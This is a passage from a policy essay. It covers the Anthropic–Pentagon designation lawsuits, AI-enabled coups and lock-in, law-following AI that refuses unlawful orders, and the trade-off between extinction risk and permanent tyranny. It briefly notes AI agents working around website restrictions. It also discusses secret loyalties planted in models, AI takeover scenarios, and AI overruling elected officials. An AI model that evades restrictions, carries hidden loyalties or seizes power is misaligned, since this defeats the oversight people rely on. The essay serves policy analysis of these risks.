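Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because two different laws were involved. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. Judge Lin suspended the ban and the designation on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public. She also found that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no evidence that it would sabotage anything.

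By then the government had mostly abandoned its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Once Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see how people use it.

The newer law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, whatever their motives. Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

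Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Although Anthropic had persuaded one court that the government broke the law, the Pentagon was still preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's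 models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

#### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elected the president and Congress, but not Amodei. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, officers would have to check several contracts before acting, and a supplier might add conditions during a war. A government lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception, an arrangement no army could sensibly depend on.

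Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the Pentagon also called the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them. This offers limited reassurance, because a secretary of defense can rewrite the military's policy on autonomous weapons, and federal agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such purchases into a record of where nearly everyone goes.

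Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful only because Congress never imagined it. The company also knows more than its customers about what Claude gets wrong, and a customer who dislikes its terms can buy from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic.

Both arguments are reasons for Congress to set the limits. Companies are poorly placed to decide how a country fights, as shown by Anthropic's terms, which protect Americans but not foreigners from mass surveillance. But if Congress does nothing and suppliers are not allowed to set limits, the decision is left to the officials who most need limits.

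### Statutes and courts

The two courts decided only how the Pentagon may treat a company that objects to the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. A statute on those uses would give judges more to enforce.

Courts have stopped presidents, even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and he gave them back at once. A president with an automated administration might find it easier to defy such a ruling.

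Judges can also act quickly if they want to. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the appeals court took 200 days to decide, even on an expedited schedule, and left the designation it was reviewing in force throughout. Under Amodei's proposed 60-day wait between models, a company could build three generations of AI in 200 days.

The appeals court had explained its caution in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such deference is reasonable when the alternative is for judges to choose the military's software. But a government would probably use transformative AI first for national security, where courts defer most.

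Anthropic was also an unusually lucky plaintiff, because Trump and Hegseth had announced its punishment on social media. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it, so they can't sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their calls.

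A government with a majority in Congress could also repeal an inconvenient statute. Changing the Constitution would be much harder, since an amendment needs the approval of 38 states. But judges can reinterpret the Constitution. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president replaces officials with loyal AI, and the courts give in to pressure and allow it.

### What overseers of secret surveillance caught and missed

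Congress played little part in the Anthropic dispute. The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and explain his decision. He sent them letters, but the letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered.

American surveillance offers a longer record of how well oversight works in secret. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry exposed decades of illegal spying on Americans. Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a secret court to approve surveillance.

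From 2006, that court let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The law allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that the whole collection was relevant because records of terrorists' calls were somewhere in it, and the judges accepted this.

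The overseers did catch serious violations. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for phone numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been comparing new records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this safeguard had never worked effectively. For about six months he made the agency get the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies.

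However, the violations had lasted more than two and a half years, and the judges learned of them only because the government reported itself. The court also overlooked the bigger question of whether the law allowed the program at all. No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed it until 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the program to the press.

Some senators on the intelligence committee knew about the NSA program earlier and warned that the public would be stunned, but secrecy rules kept them from saying why. In March 2013 one of them publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program, and the next month Congress voted to end it.

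This history supports Anthropic's argument. For seven years, the officials and judges who knew about the program treated it as lawful. A company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had no contractual reason to refuse to run it.

AI could make this kind of oversight much better. One system could log every search and another could check the logs, so someone would notice 15,900 unapproved numbers on the first day. But the results would have to go to people outside the agency who understood them, which is why Davidson and colleagues want legislatures as well as governments to hire technical experts. The overseers would also need some protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticized the telephone program. That left the board with too few members to act.

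An agency run mostly by AI would also employ fewer people who might expose its abuses. Snowden could reveal the program because he worked with NSA systems and disapproved of what he saw.

### Several suppliers and their terms

If a government follows Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy AI from several companies, and one of them has secretly made its models loyal to its chief executive, the others' models can still resist. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that:

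- government AI should not serve partisan interests
- no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup
- any centralized AI project should have protections against coups built in

The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers. Biddle (2026) obtained contract records through a lawsuit that show it working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon from any one company, but it also makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore a company's limits. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

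Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing to help with some abuse, independently of the others. A government with one supplier would get no help 80% of the time. With five suppliers, it needs only one to agree, and all five would refuse about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Competition between suppliers therefore makes their terms a weaker restraint on the government, unless the law imposes the same terms on all of them.

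Buying robots from several companies may not prevent one of them from staging a coup either. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, as long as the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's robots, and a fifth were enough to seize the capital, five companies could attempt a coup instead of one. Having several suppliers helps only if the other companies' robots would step in, so someone has to decide beforehand whose orders those robots would follow if the normal chain of command broke down.

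Suppliers' terms are also hard to enforce. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no way of finding out whether the Pentagon kept them. Davidson and colleagues prefer terms that the technology itself enforces, because a leader can't simply remove them. But the more power a company has to enforce its limits, the stronger the government's case for treating it as a threat. A supplier that could switch off a model during a battle would be exactly the risk that Michael described, and Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the company had no such power.

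The Cairo Review predicts that the government will take a harder line with an AI company once its model becomes strategically indispensable. If the company refused some uses, officials would probably turn to procurement, export controls, security classification or the Defense Production Act. A supplier is therefore most likely to succeed in restricting how its model is used while the government can manage without it, which is also when the supplier is most likely to lose the contract.

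### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it could perhaps also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors developed this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents in high-stakes jobs, such as those in government, to serve their superiors but refuse to violate a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that stays loyal to its boss even when that means breaking the law.

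Older proposals called for programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can read ordinary legal texts and reason about them. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on corporations, even though an agent isn't a person.

An AI that refuses to carry out crimes is useful even if nobody can prosecute the person who ordered them. Such refusal is especially valuable at the top of a government, where punishment after the fact works badly. Former American presidents, for example, have had broad immunity from prosecution for official acts since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024.

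#### Whose reading of the law

What the law requires is often unclear. Lin and the appeals court examined largely the same events and disagreed about whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. An AI told to carry out Trump's ban in February would have had to guess which of them was right. If it had followed the Justice Department's reading of the law, it would also have run the telephone program without objecting. But if it had followed its own reading, a machine would have been overruling elected officials, and the company that trained it would have regained much of the veto the Pentagon objected to.

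A sensible compromise would be for the AI to refuse only in clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a court or another independent body. Shooting peaceful protesters, canceling an election and ignoring a final court order are clear enough to refuse. This compromise would allow many ordinary abuses but block much of what a would-be dictator needs done.

An AI can also follow the law and still do wrong. A human official may quietly neglect to enforce a cruel law, but a law-following AI might enforce it perfectly. A government that could change the law would therefore gain from having such an AI. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that uses an AI as an engineer and has it obey any legal instruction. When a manager asks it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, it complies because no law forbids this. They would therefore add specific prohibitions to the general duty to obey the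 law.

An AI can also break the law without detecting it. Someone planning a coup could divide the plan into thousands of harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different copy of the model, or lie about what the tasks are for. Human plotters deceive their subordinates too, but soldiers can learn about the plot by talking to each other and reading the news. AI agents would need some similar way to find out what the whole operation was doing.

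American law might discourage companies from building a model that refuses illegal orders. The appeals court held that a supplier can be a risk if it manipulates a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. A model that refused an order it wrongly classified as illegal might fit that description. Its maker could reply that the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, but the Pentagon would presumably insist on deciding what was lawful. Congress could solve this by requiring military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and by protecting suppliers who comply.

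#### Keeping the safeguards in place

Davidson and colleagues propose several measures for developers that would make refusal more reliable:

- Publish rules that forbid AI to help with a coup, and have several independent groups test whether models obey them.
- Forbid AI that does research to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties.
- Let auditors examine models, their training data and the code used to train them.
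- Design security to stop even senior executives from using models without safeguards.
- Tell outsiders what models can do and how the company uses its computing power, and give several independent groups access to the best models.

Governments would require these measures through contracts, regulation and legislation. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. They still expect the measures to help, partly because a leader who never gets an easy opportunity may never consider a coup. They also argue that leaders who don't yet know who will have the most powerful AI have a selfish reason to support strong protections for everyone.

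This reasoning is more convincing for a government that buys its AI than for one that trains its own. A government with its own model could choose the training data, write the rules and classify the audits. Even a government that only had a company's weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. In either case, the public would depend on people inside the project to object, unless a law gave outsiders access or foreign partners could switch the AI off, as in a project shared by several governments.

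A law could limit how many armed robots one commander controls and require a minimum number of human soldiers and police officers. These limits would be easier to check than a model's loyalties, because inspectors could count robots and people without understanding how the AI works. A president could order the army to ignore the limits, but while enough soldiers were human, carrying out the order would depend on people who might refuse.

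## Weighing extinction against permanent tyranny

Legal limits can't remove every chance that a government will abuse transformative AI. Anyone who wants a state monopoly to make extinction less likely therefore has to decide how much extra risk of permanent tyranny to accept. A treaty with inspectors or an agency with a veto raises a milder form of the same question, since each gives officials some power they could misuse.

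### Why permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never develop technology to anywhere near its limits, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further change. In flawed realization, they do develop it, but the result is dismal and nobody can fix it. In subsequent ruination, they make a good start but lose it later. A permanent tyranny would usually count as permanent stagnation if the regime froze technology, or as flawed realization if the regime used it.

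Bostrom calls all four classes "of comparable seriousness". In his view, extinction is so much worse than other disasters because humanity loses its future, and a tyranny that never ended would spoil most of that future too. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, since survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years.

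In *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a future in which civilization survives but can never escape a terrible condition that leaves it almost worthless. EA Forum's *Dystopia* explains that he distinguishes three kinds by how many inhabitants want it. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired one, nobody wants it but nobody can organize an escape. In a desired one, most people are content with a world that is missing something essential. A government monopoly would most obviously lead to the enforced kind, though a ruler with superhuman AI might be able to change what people want.

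What counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian might have to apply the word to a world where everyone forever enjoyed the quality of life that the most privileged people in the richest countries have now, because so much more happiness would have been possible. Hardly anyone would risk extinction to avoid such a world. So we need to know how bad extinction and tyranny are relative to each other, not just that both are existential catastrophes.

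### A rule for the trade

Let the badness of extinction be 1 and the badness of permanent tyranny be w. If a policy leaves an extinction risk of E and a tyranny risk of T, its expected loss is

E + wT

A monopoly is worth having only if it makes this total smaller, which happens when

fall in extinction risk > w × rise in tyranny risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that a monopoly would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 7% and raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 2% to 8%. Extinction risk falls by 3 percentage points and tyranny risk rises by 6, so the monopoly has the lower expected loss only if w, the badness of tyranny relative to extinction, is below one half. If w is one half, both policies have an expected loss of 11%.

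A person can find their own w by imagining that permanent tyranny is certain unless they press a button. If they press it, there is some chance that everyone dies, and otherwise the future goes well. Their w is the chance of extinction at which pressing and not pressing seem equally good to them. Someone who would press it even with a 50% chance of extinction should reject the monopoly in the example. Someone who would press it even if extinction were certain thinks tyranny is worse than extinction, so their w is above 1.

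Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe of any kind. That amounts to setting w at 1. In the example, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 88% without the monopoly and 85% with it, so someone following maxipok would reject the monopoly. Bostrom doesn't treat the rule as absolute. He accepts that one existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

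### How bad permanent tyranny would be

People who care only about those now alive will probably choose a fairly low w. Extinction would kill all of them, while even very brutal regimes leave most of their subjects alive. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this comparison in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, but 75% of the population was still alive after three years.

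Counting future generations pushes w toward 1, even if the tyranny is comfortable. A population of a billion on Earth would live 10¹⁸ years of life in total over a billion years. Bostrom estimates that biological humans who spread through space could have at least 10³⁴. A regime that kept everyone on Earth would therefore preserve about one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible years of life, which is hardly better than extinction on this way of counting. So people who worry about extinction mainly for the sake of the distant future have little reason to accept a stagnant tyranny to avoid it. They would have more reason if they expected the ruler to settle other planets and treat the settlers well.

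Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. That is plausible for the regime Orwell described, which exists to inflict pain, because most of its subjects might have been better off never being born. It is less plausible for a ruler who only wants to stay in power. By Caplan's own account, the totalitarian regimes of the last century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep control, and they used the rest to try to remake human nature.

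#### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

A monopoly is often meant to prevent an AI takeover, which might or might not kill everyone. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, compares an AI takeover with a takeover by humans.

Davidson starts from the claim that AI models live up to human moral standards better than humans do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward models only for being helpful, honest and kind. But an AI or a person who had seized power would not be typical. The AI's training must have gone badly wrong, and its aims could be very bad, because nobody knows much about what future AI will value. Davidson thinks the failure would mainly show that developers hadn't made the AI cooperative, and that they might still have given it fairly decent aims.

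People willing to take over the world are more likely than most to be ruthless and self-obsessed. Humans are also capable of sadism and revenge, which Davidson thinks are less likely in AI. Someone who already ruled the world and had plenty of everything might have little reason to mistreat people. But human rulers make disastrous mistakes that a much smarter AI would avoid, unless they take the AI's advice.

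Davidson leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, but he sees a serious problem with his own argument. Developers may train future models mostly on automated tasks that reward them for getting work done, and such models might fill the future with something that has hardly any value to people.

Much of Davidson's case rests on how pleasant chatbots were in early 2025. By the end of 2026, AI agents had attacked outside computer systems and worked around restrictions on real websites, which makes it harder to extrapolate from how they behave in conversation. Davidson also asks how well the winner would use the future, which is a different question from whether people now alive would survive. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so he might not count it as extinction if AI killed us all and then built a flourishing civilization, though most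 parents would.

If Davidson is right, w is above 1 for someone who expects a takeover of either kind and judges it by its effect on the long-run future. That person should reject any monopoly that raises the risk of human takeover by as much as it lowers the risk of AI takeover. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI takeover would kill everyone, and who cares mainly about people alive today, would reach the opposite conclusion.

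### Fear as a route to tyranny

Caplan's chapter is mostly about why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, didn't last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan denies that these systems collapsed because they were unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

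He thinks the successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from making this comparison by cutting the country off, as North Korea has done, but the country would then fall behind until its neighbors could remove the regime at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbors, so it could stagnate indefinitely, and its leaders would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible.

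Caplan particularly worries that people might create such a government out of fear of something else. He expects the risk of totalitarianism to rise when a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world. The resulting world government would begin democratically, but if it became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it. He concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated their problems and underrated moderation.

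Past exaggerations are a reason to check the evidence about AI carefully, but they don't show whether the danger is real this time. Caplan's account of how tyrannies end is more useful. A worldwide monopoly is best for containing dangerous inventions, as discussed earlier, but it could also remove the outside competition that helped end earlier tyrannies. A monopoly within one country would leave that competition in place, at least until the country used its AI to disarm the others.

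Bostrom had suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Forethought's scenario of a very rapid intelligence explosion directly challenges this, because the leader might need only months.

### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

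Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime must solve the problem of succession to last. He thinks better surveillance of the public would do little to help, because the main threat comes from secret skeptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose those skeptics, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

AI might solve the problem more directly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Software doesn't age, and computers can store a detailed description of a regime's aims without loss. The regime could also keep copies of its original AI and consult them when it was unclear how those aims applied to a new situation. If most of the world's economic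 and military power backed such an institution, it might be impossible to overthrow.

Ordinary error correction could keep the regime's aims from drifting. Suppose the regime keeps five copies of an AI, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, and the majority always overrules and restores the others. The regime's aims change only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same interval, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. More copies or more frequent checks would make this even rarer. But this method would not catch a flaw that all the copies shared from the start, so the regime would have to get its AI right first.

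Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had relied on the idea of lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. He admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that this part of his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* covers the idea much more fully but deals mainly with what would be technically feasible. For its analysis to apply, a regime would still have to want to bind its successors forever, keep its AI under control, and defeat every rival.

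#### If the tyranny might end

The rule should give less weight to a tyranny that eventually falls. Let q be the chance that a tyranny would be permanent, and let v be the badness of a temporary one. The weight on tyranny in general is then

qw + (1 − q)v

Someone who cares almost entirely about the long-run future might set w at 1 and v near 0, which makes the weight equal to q. If the invented 2% and 8% refer to tyranny of any length, this person should accept the monopoly as long as they think fewer than half of such tyrannies would be permanent. Mao's government killed about 65 million people, and someone who also gives weight to deaths like these would set v higher and accept the monopoly only at a lower q.

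Before AI, q was probably very small, because rulers died and depended on people who could turn against them. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, a monopoly on transformative AI would raise q as well as the chance that a tyranny begins. Historical dictatorships are therefore a poor basis for estimating q. A monopoly is less dangerous if its holder must keep using human soldiers and officials, because they could still turn against a tyrant. This holds even if a tyranny is just as likely to begin with them as without them.

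### How each risk affects the other

The rule treats extinction and tyranny as separate outcomes, but the same events could lead to either. A ruler who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the army, and couldn't rely on people to supervise it, since most of them would oppose the takeover. If the AI had aims of its own, it would be well placed to seize power for itself, which could end in extinction.

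In the example, a monopoly raised the risk of tyranny by 6 percentage points. Suppose that in a quarter of those cases the ruler lost control and the AI killed everyone. The extinction risk would fall to 8.5% instead of 7%, and the tyranny risk would rise to 6.5% instead of 8%. The monopoly would be worth it only if w were below one third.

A tyranny could also make later disasters more likely. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such states can be very effective once the leader takes a problem seriously, as the speed of Stalin's nuclear program showed. A dictator who feared losing control of AI might therefore be good at stopping others from building it, but bad at learning that his own was unsafe.

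A human takeover could prevent an AI takeover by ending the AI race, but only if the new ruler had no foreign rivals. Even then, the benefit is smaller than it looks, because a ruler who seized power with the help of obedient AI probably did so in a world where AI was fairly easy to control and an AI takeover was therefore less likely. If foreign rivals remained, the race would continue under a ruler who had already shown a willingness to take risks.

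### What the published estimates can tell us

Most published estimates of these risks are personal judgments. Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and that such figures inevitably relied on subjective judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had experts debate for months with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, and then asked for their final probabilities.

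| Who | Event | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 | Personal judgment |
| Martin Rees, an astronomer | Collapse of civilization or extinction by 2100 | 1 in 2 | Personal judgment |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | Median after debate |
| Experts in the tournament | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | Median after debate |
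| Caplan | World totalitarian government that begins within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% | Personal guess |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 10% | A guess he called "very made up" |

The figures can't go directly into the rule because they describe different events over different periods. Ord's estimate includes unrecoverable dystopias, so using it for extinction would count some tyrannies twice. Davidson's covers coups that might later fail. All the estimates also predate the AI of 2026.

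Caplan said in an Econlib post (2008) that a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people think. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers, rates the risk much lower than his estimate of 5% over 1,000 years. Spread evenly, that estimate is only about 0.5% per century, though AI is a good reason not to spread it evenly.

Caplan's conditional guesses are more directly relevant to a monopoly. He would lower his figure from 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it by 20 points, to 25%, if the number fell to one. A person who accepted these guesses and had a w of one half would favor world government only if it cut the risk of extinction over the same period by more than 10 points.

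Applying the rule requires estimates of how much a monopoly would change each risk, which the table doesn't give. Small disagreements about those changes matter a great deal. A monopoly that cut extinction risk by 1 point and raised tyranny risk by 10 would be worthwhile only for someone whose w was below 0.1, while one that cut extinction risk by 5 points and raised tyranny risk by 1 would be worthwhile for anyone whose w was below 5.

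Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion because, as Bostrom notes, the chance of a hidden mistake in an analysis can easily be larger than the risk it was meant to measure. Suppose a government's lawyers and engineers put the chance of tyranny under their safeguards at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance they have overlooked something, in which case the true risk is 30%. The total risk is about 3.1%, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. The same reasoning applies to a company that reports a tiny risk of losing control of its AI.

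### Whether rights forbid the trade

Some people would reject the calculation altogether. They think a government may not gamble with certain rights, such as the right not to live under a ruler one can never remove, even to produce a better result on average. A government that set up a monopoly would itself create the danger of tyranny. If it declined, and a company's AI then killed everyone, it would only have failed to prevent the disaster.

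This distinction is weaker than it seems, because a government that lets companies build dangerous AI also has some responsibility for what happens. People also have a right not to be killed. A right against tyranny can't rule out every policy that makes tyranny slightly more likely, because then no country could have an army.

It makes more sense to treat rights as limiting how much risk officials may impose. A country might refuse any policy that carried more than, say, a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, however many points it took off the risk of extinction. Both policies in the example would exceed that limit, since the tyranny risk is 2% even without a monopoly. The country would have to look for a third policy and decide what to do if none met the limit. I doubt many people would hold to the limit if the alternative were near-certain extinction, but few would abandon it to gain 3 points.

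### Who should decide

Every step so far requires somebody to choose w, and the people who write about existential risk are a small and unusual group. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a book chapter revised from a 2021 paper, raises this objection. It argues that the field has mostly relied on total utilitarianism, a strong priority for the distant future, and the hope that technology will turn humans into something better. Few people hold all three views. In a survey cited in the chapter, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism.

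Cremer and Kemp also say it is unclear how anyone could check Ord's one-in-six estimate, and that a figure can make one person's values look like a scientific finding. They would study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

They fear that the response to a risk may do more harm than the risk itself. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. Congress passed the Patriot Act, for example, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments could use a threat of extinction to justify almost anything. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity and size of each disaster. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that such powers save lives.

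Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and wider votes to decide which risks to take. They think ordinary people would be more cautious than experts, and they complain that researchers too readily dismiss the option of stopping a dangerous technology. That option matters here because the rule can only rank the policies someone has included. A monopoly might rank above unregulated companies but below a ban or regulated companies.

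One reply is that majorities can choose badly, as when Venezuelans elected a president who then dismantled their democracy. Cremer and Kemp partly answer this because they want people to deliberate with good information before they vote, which an ordinary election doesn't require.

It is harder to say who should take part. An American assembly couldn't consent on behalf of the other 96% of humanity, and no assembly can include the people who would be born under a permanent tyranny or would never be born because of an extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite mathematical work suggesting that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones. That is a reason to consult widely about the probabilities, but it doesn't settle whose values should determine w.

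Citizens can't weigh the dangers of a model whose abilities are classified, and officials who expected a rival to finish first would not wait months for an assembly to report. But an assembly could discuss how much risk is acceptable before an emergency, without seeing any secret model. If nobody asks the public, a president or a few executives will choose w for everyone, probably without writing it down.

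Voters who regret an ordinary democratic decision can usually reverse it at the next election, but a majority that approved a monopoly might be unable to take its approval back. That is a good reason to require much more than a bare majority, and to give the monopoly an expiry date that falls while people still have the power to enforce it.
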